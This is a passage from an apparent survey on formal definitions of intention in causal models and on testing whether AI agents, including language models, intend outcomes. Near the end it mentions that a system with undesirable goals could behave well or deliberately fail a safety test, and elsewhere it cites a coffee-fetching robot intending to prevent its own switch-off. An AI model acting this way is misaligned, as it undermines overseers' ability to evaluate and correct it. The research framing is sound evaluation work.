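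An earlier definition, published by Kleiman-Weiner and three colleagues in 2015, can be read as using the first. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) reports that they tested it against people's judgments in a survey. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) gives a version in which we forbid a variable to take the value that the agent foresees and check whether another policy becomes best. If the insurer could not pay, Bob would stay at home, but if the car could not be destroyed, he would still burn the garage. The two tests agree about Bob but disagree about Louis when he wants both deaths, because this version changes one variable at a time and so implies that he intends neither.

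The outcome counterfactual also has a role, but as something the agent believes. Bob's payout matters to the calculation because he thinks he would not get it otherwise. Likewise, Ann intends the warmth in the timer history as long as she gives no probability to a timer. (Ward and colleagues object that in some cases the definition still counts as intended an outcome that the agent does not believe it can influence.)

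In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's model, no intervention removes the goal, because the model has no variable for what the agent wants and the utility function stays the same throughout. They instead assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which implies that if another act would have been better, the agent would have done something else. This assumption also makes the agent's preferences the source of its act.

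The assumption gives the right answer in the request history. Suppose Ann values satisfying the landlord at 5, warmth at 2, and getting up at −3, so pressing is worth 4. She would still get up if the room were going to warm anyway, because staying in her chair would then be worth only 2. If the landlord were going to be satisfied anyway, staying would be worth 5, so she would not get up. She therefore intends to satisfy him and does not intend the warmth, although she foresees and welcomes it.

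But suppose warmth is also worth 5. Pressing is then worth 7, and Ann stays in her chair only if both results are guaranteed, so by the definition she intends both. The definition therefore cannot describe Davidson's man, who has two reasons to exercise but acts on only one. An agent that weighs everything it cares about is assumed to act on every reason it has.

In the habit history, Ann has the same beliefs and preferences as in the wish history, so the definition implies that she intends to warm the room. But she would press the switch even if she believed it was dead, which someone maximising expected utility would not do.

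Frankfurt's Jones case is less of a problem than before, because the definition depends on which act Jones would prefer, not on which act Black would allow. Jones intends the result as long as he doesn't know about Black.

### The choice of variables

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's answer to the case of the climber is less satisfying. They define an intended *action* as one the agent performs when it has an alternative and no alternative is better for it. They argue that the frightened climber no longer has an alternative when he lets go of the rope, so he does not let go intentionally. That is plausible, but we have to know that he let go out of fright before we can leave "hold on" out of his list of actions. The model therefore records the difference between losing one's grip and letting go on purpose without explaining it.

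They handle the case of Chisholm's nephew without this device. The nephew thinks it very unlikely that the pedestrian is his uncle, so he would rather not hit him, and hitting him is therefore not an intended action.

Other results depend on how finely the model's variables divide events. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the hit and the man's death, and only the hit stops the trolley, the person who pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death. If a single variable covers both, that person intends the death too, because the model doesn't separate it from the hit that stops the trolley. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the second model suits someone who can't imagine the hit without the death.

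A related problem is that the definition can fail to count an agent's end as intended. A student studies, at a cost of 1, to get good grades and, through them, a job. She values the grades and the job at 10 each, so studying is worth 19. If the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10, so she would still study. If the grades were guaranteed, she would get the job as well, and not studying would be worth 20, so she would not study. The grades alone therefore form a minimal set, and the definition implies that she does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that she gets from good grades. If she values that instead of the grades, she stops studying when accomplishment and the job are both guaranteed, but not when only one of them is. The job then belongs to a minimal set, so she intends to get it.

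Ashton objects that the utility function has to cover situations that make no sense, such as an insurer paying for an undamaged plane. This is harmless for Bob, since money is worth the same wherever it comes from. It matters more for a mountaineer who wants to reach a summit by climbing it. If we suppose that she stays at home but is on the summit anyway, she gains nothing she values, so the test does not show that she intends to reach it. We could add a variable for having climbed the mountain, but then we would have to suppose that she climbed it without leaving the house.

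### Oblique intent

Ashton's main objection comes from criminal law. In an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He has no wish to kill anyone, but he knows that if the bomb explodes, the passengers are virtually certain to die. If the payout is worth 100 to him, the deaths −50, and the shopping trip he would otherwise make 1, then planting the bomb is worth 50. If the payout were guaranteed, shopping would be worth 101, and he would go shopping instead. If only the deaths were guaranteed, shopping would be worth −49, and he would still plant the bomb. Under the definition Ashton objects to, he therefore intends the payout but not the deaths, which is what he would claim in court.

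This result relies on the original minimality condition. Ashton's restatement considers only smaller sets that still contain the outcome in question. The payout and the deaths together would then be a minimal set for the deaths, because the deaths alone do not change the bomber's choice. Taken literally, this wording would mean that he directly intends the deaths, and that every side effect of this kind is intended.

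English courts deal with the bomber through oblique intent, which covers results that a person does not aim at but knows to be virtually certain. Ashton adds it to the causal definition. Someone who intends an outcome o by doing a also obliquely intends a separate result r, at a chosen level of confidence C, if either of these is true:

- The probability of r, if the agent does a, is greater than C.
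- The probability of r, if the agent does a and o comes about, is greater than C.

The second clause covers cases where the bomb is unreliable. If the bomb has a 1.5 percent chance of exploding, the deaths are improbable and the first clause is not satisfied. But the insurer pays only if the bomb explodes, which would kill the passengers, so the second clause applies. The Law Commission's wording works the same way, because it depends on what the person knows would happen if he succeeded in his purpose.

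The two clauses don't refer to the agent's utilities, which makes oblique intent easier to establish, but they also don't compare the act with an alternative. If the model has a variable for whether the sun rises the next day, the bomber obliquely intends the sunrise under this definition, since it is almost certain to follow. Judges in England and Wales avoid this problem by directing juries to consider whether death was virtually certain *as a result of* the defendant's actions. Ashton's definition could avoid it by requiring that r would have been less likely without the act, which is a probabilistic form of the outcome counterfactual.

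Ann obliquely intends the warmth in the request history, and the patient obliquely intends his pain. Oblique intent therefore does not explain why people acted. This is not a flaw in the legal concept, which is meant to hold people to account for what they knowingly bring about.

### Intention in games

The 2018 definition covers a single choice by one agent, which represents the world with its own probabilities. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adapts the definition to several agents, each with its own decisions and payoffs. This answers the objection that the result of an act often depends on other agents, who choose with their own interests in mind.

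The conditions are nearly the same, except that we calculate expected utility assuming that every agent follows a given policy. In Hammond and colleagues' example, one robot in a warehouse can move quickly, at the risk of breaking something, and a second robot patrols if it sees the first moving quickly. Patrolling obstructs the first robot. They conclude that the second robot does not intend the obstruction, because it is trying to affect its own payoff. The conclusion is correct, since the first robot's payoff has no influence on the second's. But their test treats payoffs as variables that we can hold fixed, and any agent loses its motive if we guarantee its payoff. The model has no variable for what the patrol achieves, so we cannot use it to explain more specifically why the robot patrols.

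Hammond and colleagues also replace the agent's private beliefs with an objective model that all the agents know. They think this may suit a designer or arbiter who has to judge several agents from outside, but it doesn't suit agents who are mistaken. If warmth is worth 5 to Ann and getting up costs 3, then in an objective model that includes her hidden timer, staying in her chair is worth 5 and pressing is worth only 2. Pressing is then not her best option, so the definition implies that she intends nothing by it.

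When a model has several agents, we again have to decide what an intervention holds fixed. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made after the agents have chosen their policies from those the agents know about beforehand and can adapt to. In their model of the British home insurance market, a ban on charging new and existing customers different prices leaves the average customer worse off, because the insurers foresee the ban and raise their prices.

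The difference also matters when Ann shares the room with Tom, who leaves the heater to her. If we keep his policy fixed and suppose that she stays in her chair, the room stays cold, so by the definition she presses the switch in order to warm it. If he knows in advance that she will stay there, he presses the switch himself. The room then gets warm without her help, so by the same definition she does not press the switch in order to warm it. Hammond and colleagues keep the other agents' policies fixed in their definition and suggest the alternative as a possible extension.

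## Inferring intentions from behaviour, 2024 to 2026

To apply Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention to Ann, we need her probabilities and utilities, which someone watching through her window doesn't know. He sees her press the switch and feels the room warm up, but this happens in all four of her histories. To learn more, he has to change her circumstances and see whether she still presses the switch. Two lines of work have made this idea precise. Ward and colleagues start with a definition that refers to the agent's preferences, then prove when behaviour is enough to apply it. Compagno starts with the behaviour and assumes nothing about utilities.

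### Intending an outcome in a setting

Ward and colleagues use causal models in which some variables are the agent's decisions and others are its utilities. A policy is a rule that gives a decision for each thing the agent might observe before deciding. A setting assigns a value to each background condition.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intending to affect a variable separately from intending a particular outcome. Ward and colleagues have a single definition, which is about particular outcomes in particular settings. An agent with policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if the outcome belongs to a set of outcomes, each with its own list of settings, that meets two conditions:

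1. For at least one alternative policy in the reference set, EU(alternative, with these outcomes as under π in these settings) ≥ EU(π).
2. The first condition fails if we remove any outcomes from the set or any settings from the lists.

The main example is a program that recommends videos. The user is equally likely to be in the mood for comedy or drama, and the program receives her mood as an input. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive. She watches if the video suits her mood or is addictive, and the program scores 1 if she watches and 0 if she doesn't.

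Suppose the program always shows addictive videos. She always watches, so this policy is worth 1, whereas always showing comedy is worth only 0.5. But if she were certain to watch whenever she was in the mood for drama, always showing comedy would be worth 1 too. So, compared with always showing comedy, the program intentionally causes her to watch when she is in the mood for drama. It does not intentionally cause her to watch when she is in the mood for comedy, because she would have watched the comedy anyway. If we add "always show drama" to the reference set, both outcomes count as intentional.

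The program could also match each video to the user's mood, a policy worth 1 without any guarantee. If the reference set includes this policy, the program intends nothing by showing addictive videos, just as Buridan's donkey intends nothing by taking one bale rather than the other. Ward and colleagues conclude that the program intentionally causes the user to watch, but this follows only if we leave out the harmless policy, the one a critic of addictive videos would most want to include in the comparison.

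The settings matter when the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The program cannot make her fall asleep, but it benefits from this more than from anything else. Since Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require the intended outcome to be the best one possible, their definition implies that the program intends her to watch only when she falls asleep. Ward and colleagues get the opposite result. When she falls asleep, the app keeps running regardless of what the program has shown, so guaranteeing this outcome would not improve any alternative, and the second condition excludes it. They also prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. The agent must therefore believe a refined version of the outcome counterfactual.

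The arrows of a model are sometimes enough to rule out an intention, because an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility. No arrow leads from Alice's car to Bob's utility, so Bob does not intend to destroy the car, whatever the numbers are. But the arrows alone never establish an intention. Ward and colleagues prove only that, for any graph with such a path, the agent intends the outcome under *some* equations and probabilities. The request history has such a path if Ann values warmth at all, but with the values in the earlier example she intends only to satisfy the landlord.

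The same graphical conditions apply to instrumental control incentives, a concept that Tom Everitt and colleagues introduced in 2021 for variables whose control would affect an agent's utility. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that their definition captures instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. For example, a robot that has to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans and to prevent anyone from switching it off first.

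### When behaviour is enough

In the behavioural version, Ward and colleagues represent an agent by a policy oracle, which gives the policy the agent would follow after each intervention on its environment. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it would change its policy were the outcome guaranteed. The outcome may again be part of a larger set, which must be minimal, but the definition no longer refers to utilities.

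An observer can use this test to distinguish two of Ann's histories that looked the same on the original evening. On another evening, the observer heats the room beforehand and tells her that it will stay warm. In the wish history she stays in her chair, but in the request history she still gets up and presses the switch for the landlord.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree under two assumptions:

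- The agent is robustly optimal, which means that after every intervention its policy maximises its expected utility.
- The agent keeps to its policy instead of an alternative only if its policy is strictly better.

First, suppose the agent changes its policy when we guarantee certain outcomes. Its old policy already produced those outcomes, so guaranteeing them doesn't change that policy's value. A robustly optimal agent would not switch to a worse policy, so the new one must be at least as good under the guarantee, as the subjective definition requires. Conversely, suppose some alternative would be at least as good once we had guaranteed the outcomes. If it would be better, a robustly optimal agent switches. If it would be equally good, the agent might keep its old policy, so we need the second assumption to conclude that it switches.

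The recommender example shows why the second assumption matters. No kind of video lowers the program's utility more than another, so if the user were certain to watch, every policy would have a value of 1. Without the second assumption, the program could keep showing addictive videos, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it had not intended them to make her watch. The test is therefore unreliable for acts that do not lower the agent's utility.

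Robust optimality is a much stronger assumption, because an agent can adapt to every change only if it knows about every change. If the observer secretly sets a timer to warm the room, Ann still presses the switch, and he might wrongly conclude that she isn't pressing it for warmth.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because an agent that isn't optimal may change its behaviour for irrelevant reasons. Suppose in the request history a warm room makes Ann so drowsy that she forgets about the landlord. She then stays in her chair when the observer heats the room, so by the behavioural definition she had been pressing for warmth. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a very broad range of systems may have intentions under this definition, and they consider it more appropriate for systems that can be better modelled as maximising utility.

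### A coin, a banana and a translation

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to experiments that Lauro di Langosco and colleagues had done with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so a program that reached the end also got the coin. When the coin was then put directly in front of the trained program, it still ran to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. They conclude that another program, trained with coins in many places, did intend to get the coin, because it went wherever the coin was.

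The first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own. The definition also requires checking every larger set of outcomes that includes getting the coin, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible in practice.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, by changing its prompt. In one case, a user who fears a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 tells the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. If the user adds that an ambulance is already coming, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help.

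In another case, Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit, but it stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana. If the user mentioned an apple instead, GPT-4 kept steering towards bananas. The apple case is a useful control because any change to a prompt is likely to change the reply. Ward and colleagues present these cases as demonstrations, printing single conversations without reporting how often GPT-4 responded in these ways.

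In a third case, the behavioural definition gave the wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had been translating to teach the user how to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues give two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised that the instructions were about C-4 until the added sentence named it, much as Chisholm's nephew did not recognise his uncle. Teaching the user would then have been unintentional. Or GPT-4 may have known all along, and the sentence may have changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. The teaching may then have been intentional. The two conversations don't show which interpretation is right, but on either one the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome.

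### Taking an effect away

In *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, Compagno objects to definitions like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's because they explain what people do by what it would be best for them to do. He thinks we should find out what people are aiming at before we ask whether they have chosen well.

Smoking is Compagno's main example. It gives pleasure and damages the lungs, and a smoker who quits loses the pleasure and avoids further damage. Causation alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two effects. But if cigarettes stopped giving pleasure, the smoker would quit, whereas if they stopped damaging the lungs, she would carry on. Pleasure is therefore an intended effect and lung damage is not, although she knows about both. The first of these conditionals is close to the means counterfactual, but Compagno changes what cigarettes do rather than what the smoker believes, so she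 would quit only after noticing the change.

He represents such hypotheses with a final model, which is a causal model with two kinds of label. "Do" marks the variable that the agent sets, and "want" marks at least one effect of that variable as intended. The "want" label expresses the hypothesis that the agent would not have done the act if it had not wanted the effect, but it does not add a variable for a state of mind. An early version, *Final models* (2023), already contains both labels.

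For example, a fire produces heat and light. To test the hypothesis that people light fires only for heat, Compagno suggests observing them in summer, when their rooms are already warm, and under different lighting. If the hypothesis is right, they will not light fires in warm rooms, and the lighting will not affect whether they light one.

Compagno overstates the result in claiming that this procedure is enough to prove that someone who does not want heat does not light a fire. In summer people may want a warm room as much as ever, but they already have one, so the observation shows only that they don't light fires they don't need. To reach the goal counterfactual, we have to assume that people who didn't care about warmth would behave like people who already had it.

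Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, calls it the fundamental problem of inferring ends that all the effects of an act occur together, although the agent may intend only some of them. His solution is "interference", which means blocking an effect and seeing whether people still perform the act. Suppose that sport makes people lose weight, which makes them fit, which makes them live longer, and that sport also wins them medals. The hypothesis is that they do sport to be fit. There are three rivals:

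- *Medals.* We could ban people from competitions. If they go on training as often as before, they weren't training for medals.
- *A longer life.* We could make them smoke and see whether they go on training.
- *Losing weight.* We can't block this without also blocking fitness. But on a diet without protein, in Compagno's model, people still lose weight and do not get fit. If they go on training, fitness was not the reason, and neither was anything that follows from it.

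These experiments can have side effects. Smoking would presumably leave people short of breath, so they might train less for reasons unrelated to how long they hoped to live. Blocking one effect at a time also fails when either of two motives would be enough to prompt the act, as with Louis's bomb. Ward and colleagues' definition avoids this by considering sets of outcomes, but an act with ten effects has 1,023 sets to test.

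### Detecting an agent in the data

In *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, Compagno and Zennaro (2026) express final models mathematically by linking two copies of a causal model. The first copy represents what would have happened if the agent had not intervened, and the second represents what did happen. In the second copy, the agent sets one variable according to the value of its goal variable in the first. For instance, someone heating a room sets the heater according to how warm the room would otherwise be.

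This gives a way to detect an agent. In Compagno and Zennaro's example, the weather and the heater both affect the room's temperature but not each other, so without an agent they should be statistically independent. If the heater tends to be on when the weather is cold, something has connected them. Compagno and Zennaro simulated 10,000 observations with and without an agent, and a standard independence test distinguished the two cases.

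Without the agent, the heater in this simulation comes on at random. The agent turns it on if the room would otherwise be cold, and off if the room would otherwise be warm. Oddly, these equations mean that when the weather is cold and the heater would have come on by itself, the agent turns it off and the room stays cold. The test still detects the agent, because it requires only that the heater depend on the weather, not that the agent achieve its goal.

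A thermostat would produce the same dependence. Compagno and Zennaro accept that we can infer an agent only if we trust the causal model and don't add the missing connection to it. They also note that the data can't reveal an agent that sets the heater to the setting the heater would have had anyway.

In a second simulation, whether an agent smokes depends on pleasure. Setting lung damage to zero did not change how often the agent smoked, but setting pleasure to zero did. The paper proves that in simple cases like this, where an act has separate effects, intervening on the effects is enough to identify which one the act depends on. The proof assumes that the agent knows the true causal structure, which Ann does not if there is a hidden timer.

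Compagno and Zennaro object that models like Ward and colleagues' represent intention as another variable in the causal system, and that this makes an effect influence its own cause. The objection doesn't seem to fit Ward and colleagues' models, which contain no variable for intention and whose arrows, by definition, never form a loop. The agent's preferences influence its decision only through the assumption that it chooses an optimal policy.

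### Tests on artificial agents

A tester can restore a program to an earlier state and run it again with a single change, which is impossible with Ann. Since many programs' outputs are partly random, the tester still has to compare how often a behaviour occurs with and without the change, rather than compare single runs.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, on grids where it had to reach a goal square. In one version, a locked door that needed a key blocked the way. In another, they removed the door, so the key was useless. They generated 100 runs for these grids. The model picked up the key in every run where it needed it, and in 17 percent of the runs where it did not.

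This is close to a direct test of whether the model fetches the key in order to get through the door, and it mostly supports that explanation. The remaining 17 percent is harder to interpret because the model picks up the key automatically when it enters the key's square, so it may sometimes have done so by accident. However, when there was no door, 75 percent of the model's mistaken moves took it towards the key. On a third type of grid, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs, compared with 75.5 percent on the same grid without a key. The model therefore seems to be drawn to the key even when the key is useless. These results concern one fairly small model in a simple environment.

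Testers who change a prompt should also compare how often the behaviour changes after a relevant sentence and after a neutral one, because language models can react to irrelevant sentences. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the experimenters interrupted a model's reasoning at 240 points, added a sentence and asked for its next action. A neutral sentence that named no action still changed the model's preferred action in 9.6 percent of cases. If GPT-4 reacted to irrelevant sentences about as often, some single conversations like those of Ward and colleagues would suggest an intention where there was none.

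In a simulation, experimenters can change the agent's goal itself. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that infers a simulated agent's beliefs and desires from the first half of its path. The experimenters changed an inferred belief or desire, recorded which goal the model then predicted, and compared it with the goal the simulated agent would pursue after the same change.

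The model did best when the experimenters changed the desires of agents it had not seen before. Its first choice was correct in 21.5 percent of cases, and the correct goal was among its top five in 47.2 percent. When they changed these agents' beliefs instead, the figures were 7.7 and 36.8 percent. The top-five results are well above chance, but even with five guesses the model missed the correct goal more than half the time. The experimenters could check its answers only because the simulator represents beliefs and desires explicitly. With a language model, a tester would first have to find out what in the network, if anything, corresponds to a goal.

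Another approach, in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), allows for inconclusive evidence. It calculates an "intention quotient" and a measure of the agent's agency from one observed run. If there was too little agency, or if the quotient falls between two thresholds, the result is inconclusive and the method generates similar scenarios to collect more evidence. Judging similarity requires a measure of distance between scenarios, so the tester has to decide which differences count, as when ranking possible worlds.

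### What behaviour leaves open

Suppose Ann presses the switch in a cold room and stays in her chair in a warm one. She may want warmth, or she may not care about the temperature but believe the landlord wants the switch tested in cold weather. Both explanations predict the same choices. The observer can separate them by arranging a cold evening on which the landlord has withdrawn his request, but only if he has thought of the second explanation. If two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation he can arrange, he cannot choose between them by watching her.

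Intentions are harder to infer from behaviour in language models than in animals. With an animal, we can usually assume that it wants to eat or escape, and then infer what it believes. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model, so many combinations fit what it does. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive theoretical limits on how well we can predict an agent's actions in a new environment from its past behaviour, even if we assume that a model of the world guides that behaviour.

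Testing can also change what the agent believes. The agent has no reason to change its behaviour unless it learns that the observer has guaranteed the outcome, but telling it may reveal more than the observer intended. For example, the sentence about the ambulance also suggests that someone has taken the symptoms seriously, and the sentence about C-4 names the explosive. The agent may also realise that it is being tested. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with undesirable goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, because doing so serves those goals. They therefore also examined the model's internal activity and found a rough map of the grid that was broadly consistent with its moves.

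In the last example, Ann presses the switch out of habit. The subjective definition, like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, implies that she intends to warm the room. The behavioural definition implies that she doesn't, because she still presses the switch when the observer has already heated the room. The two definitions can disagree because she isn't robustly optimal. The behavioural result seems better, since she would press the switch even if she believed it was dead. However, the observer would see the same behaviour if she had some purpose he hadn't thought of, so he can conclude that she isn't pressing the switch for warmth, but not that she is pressing it out of habit.

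The result may also depend on how long the test lasts. Ann presses the switch on one warm evening, but after a whole winter in a heated room she might lose the habit, and the observer would then conclude that she had been pressing it for warmth. The same problem arises for the CoinRun program, which learned to run to the right during training. It still runs to the end of the level if we move the coin only after training, but it learns to go to the coin if we also move the coin around during training. A policy oracle could describe either experiment, so before asking whether a program would change its policy, we have to decide whether it gets the chance to learn a new one.
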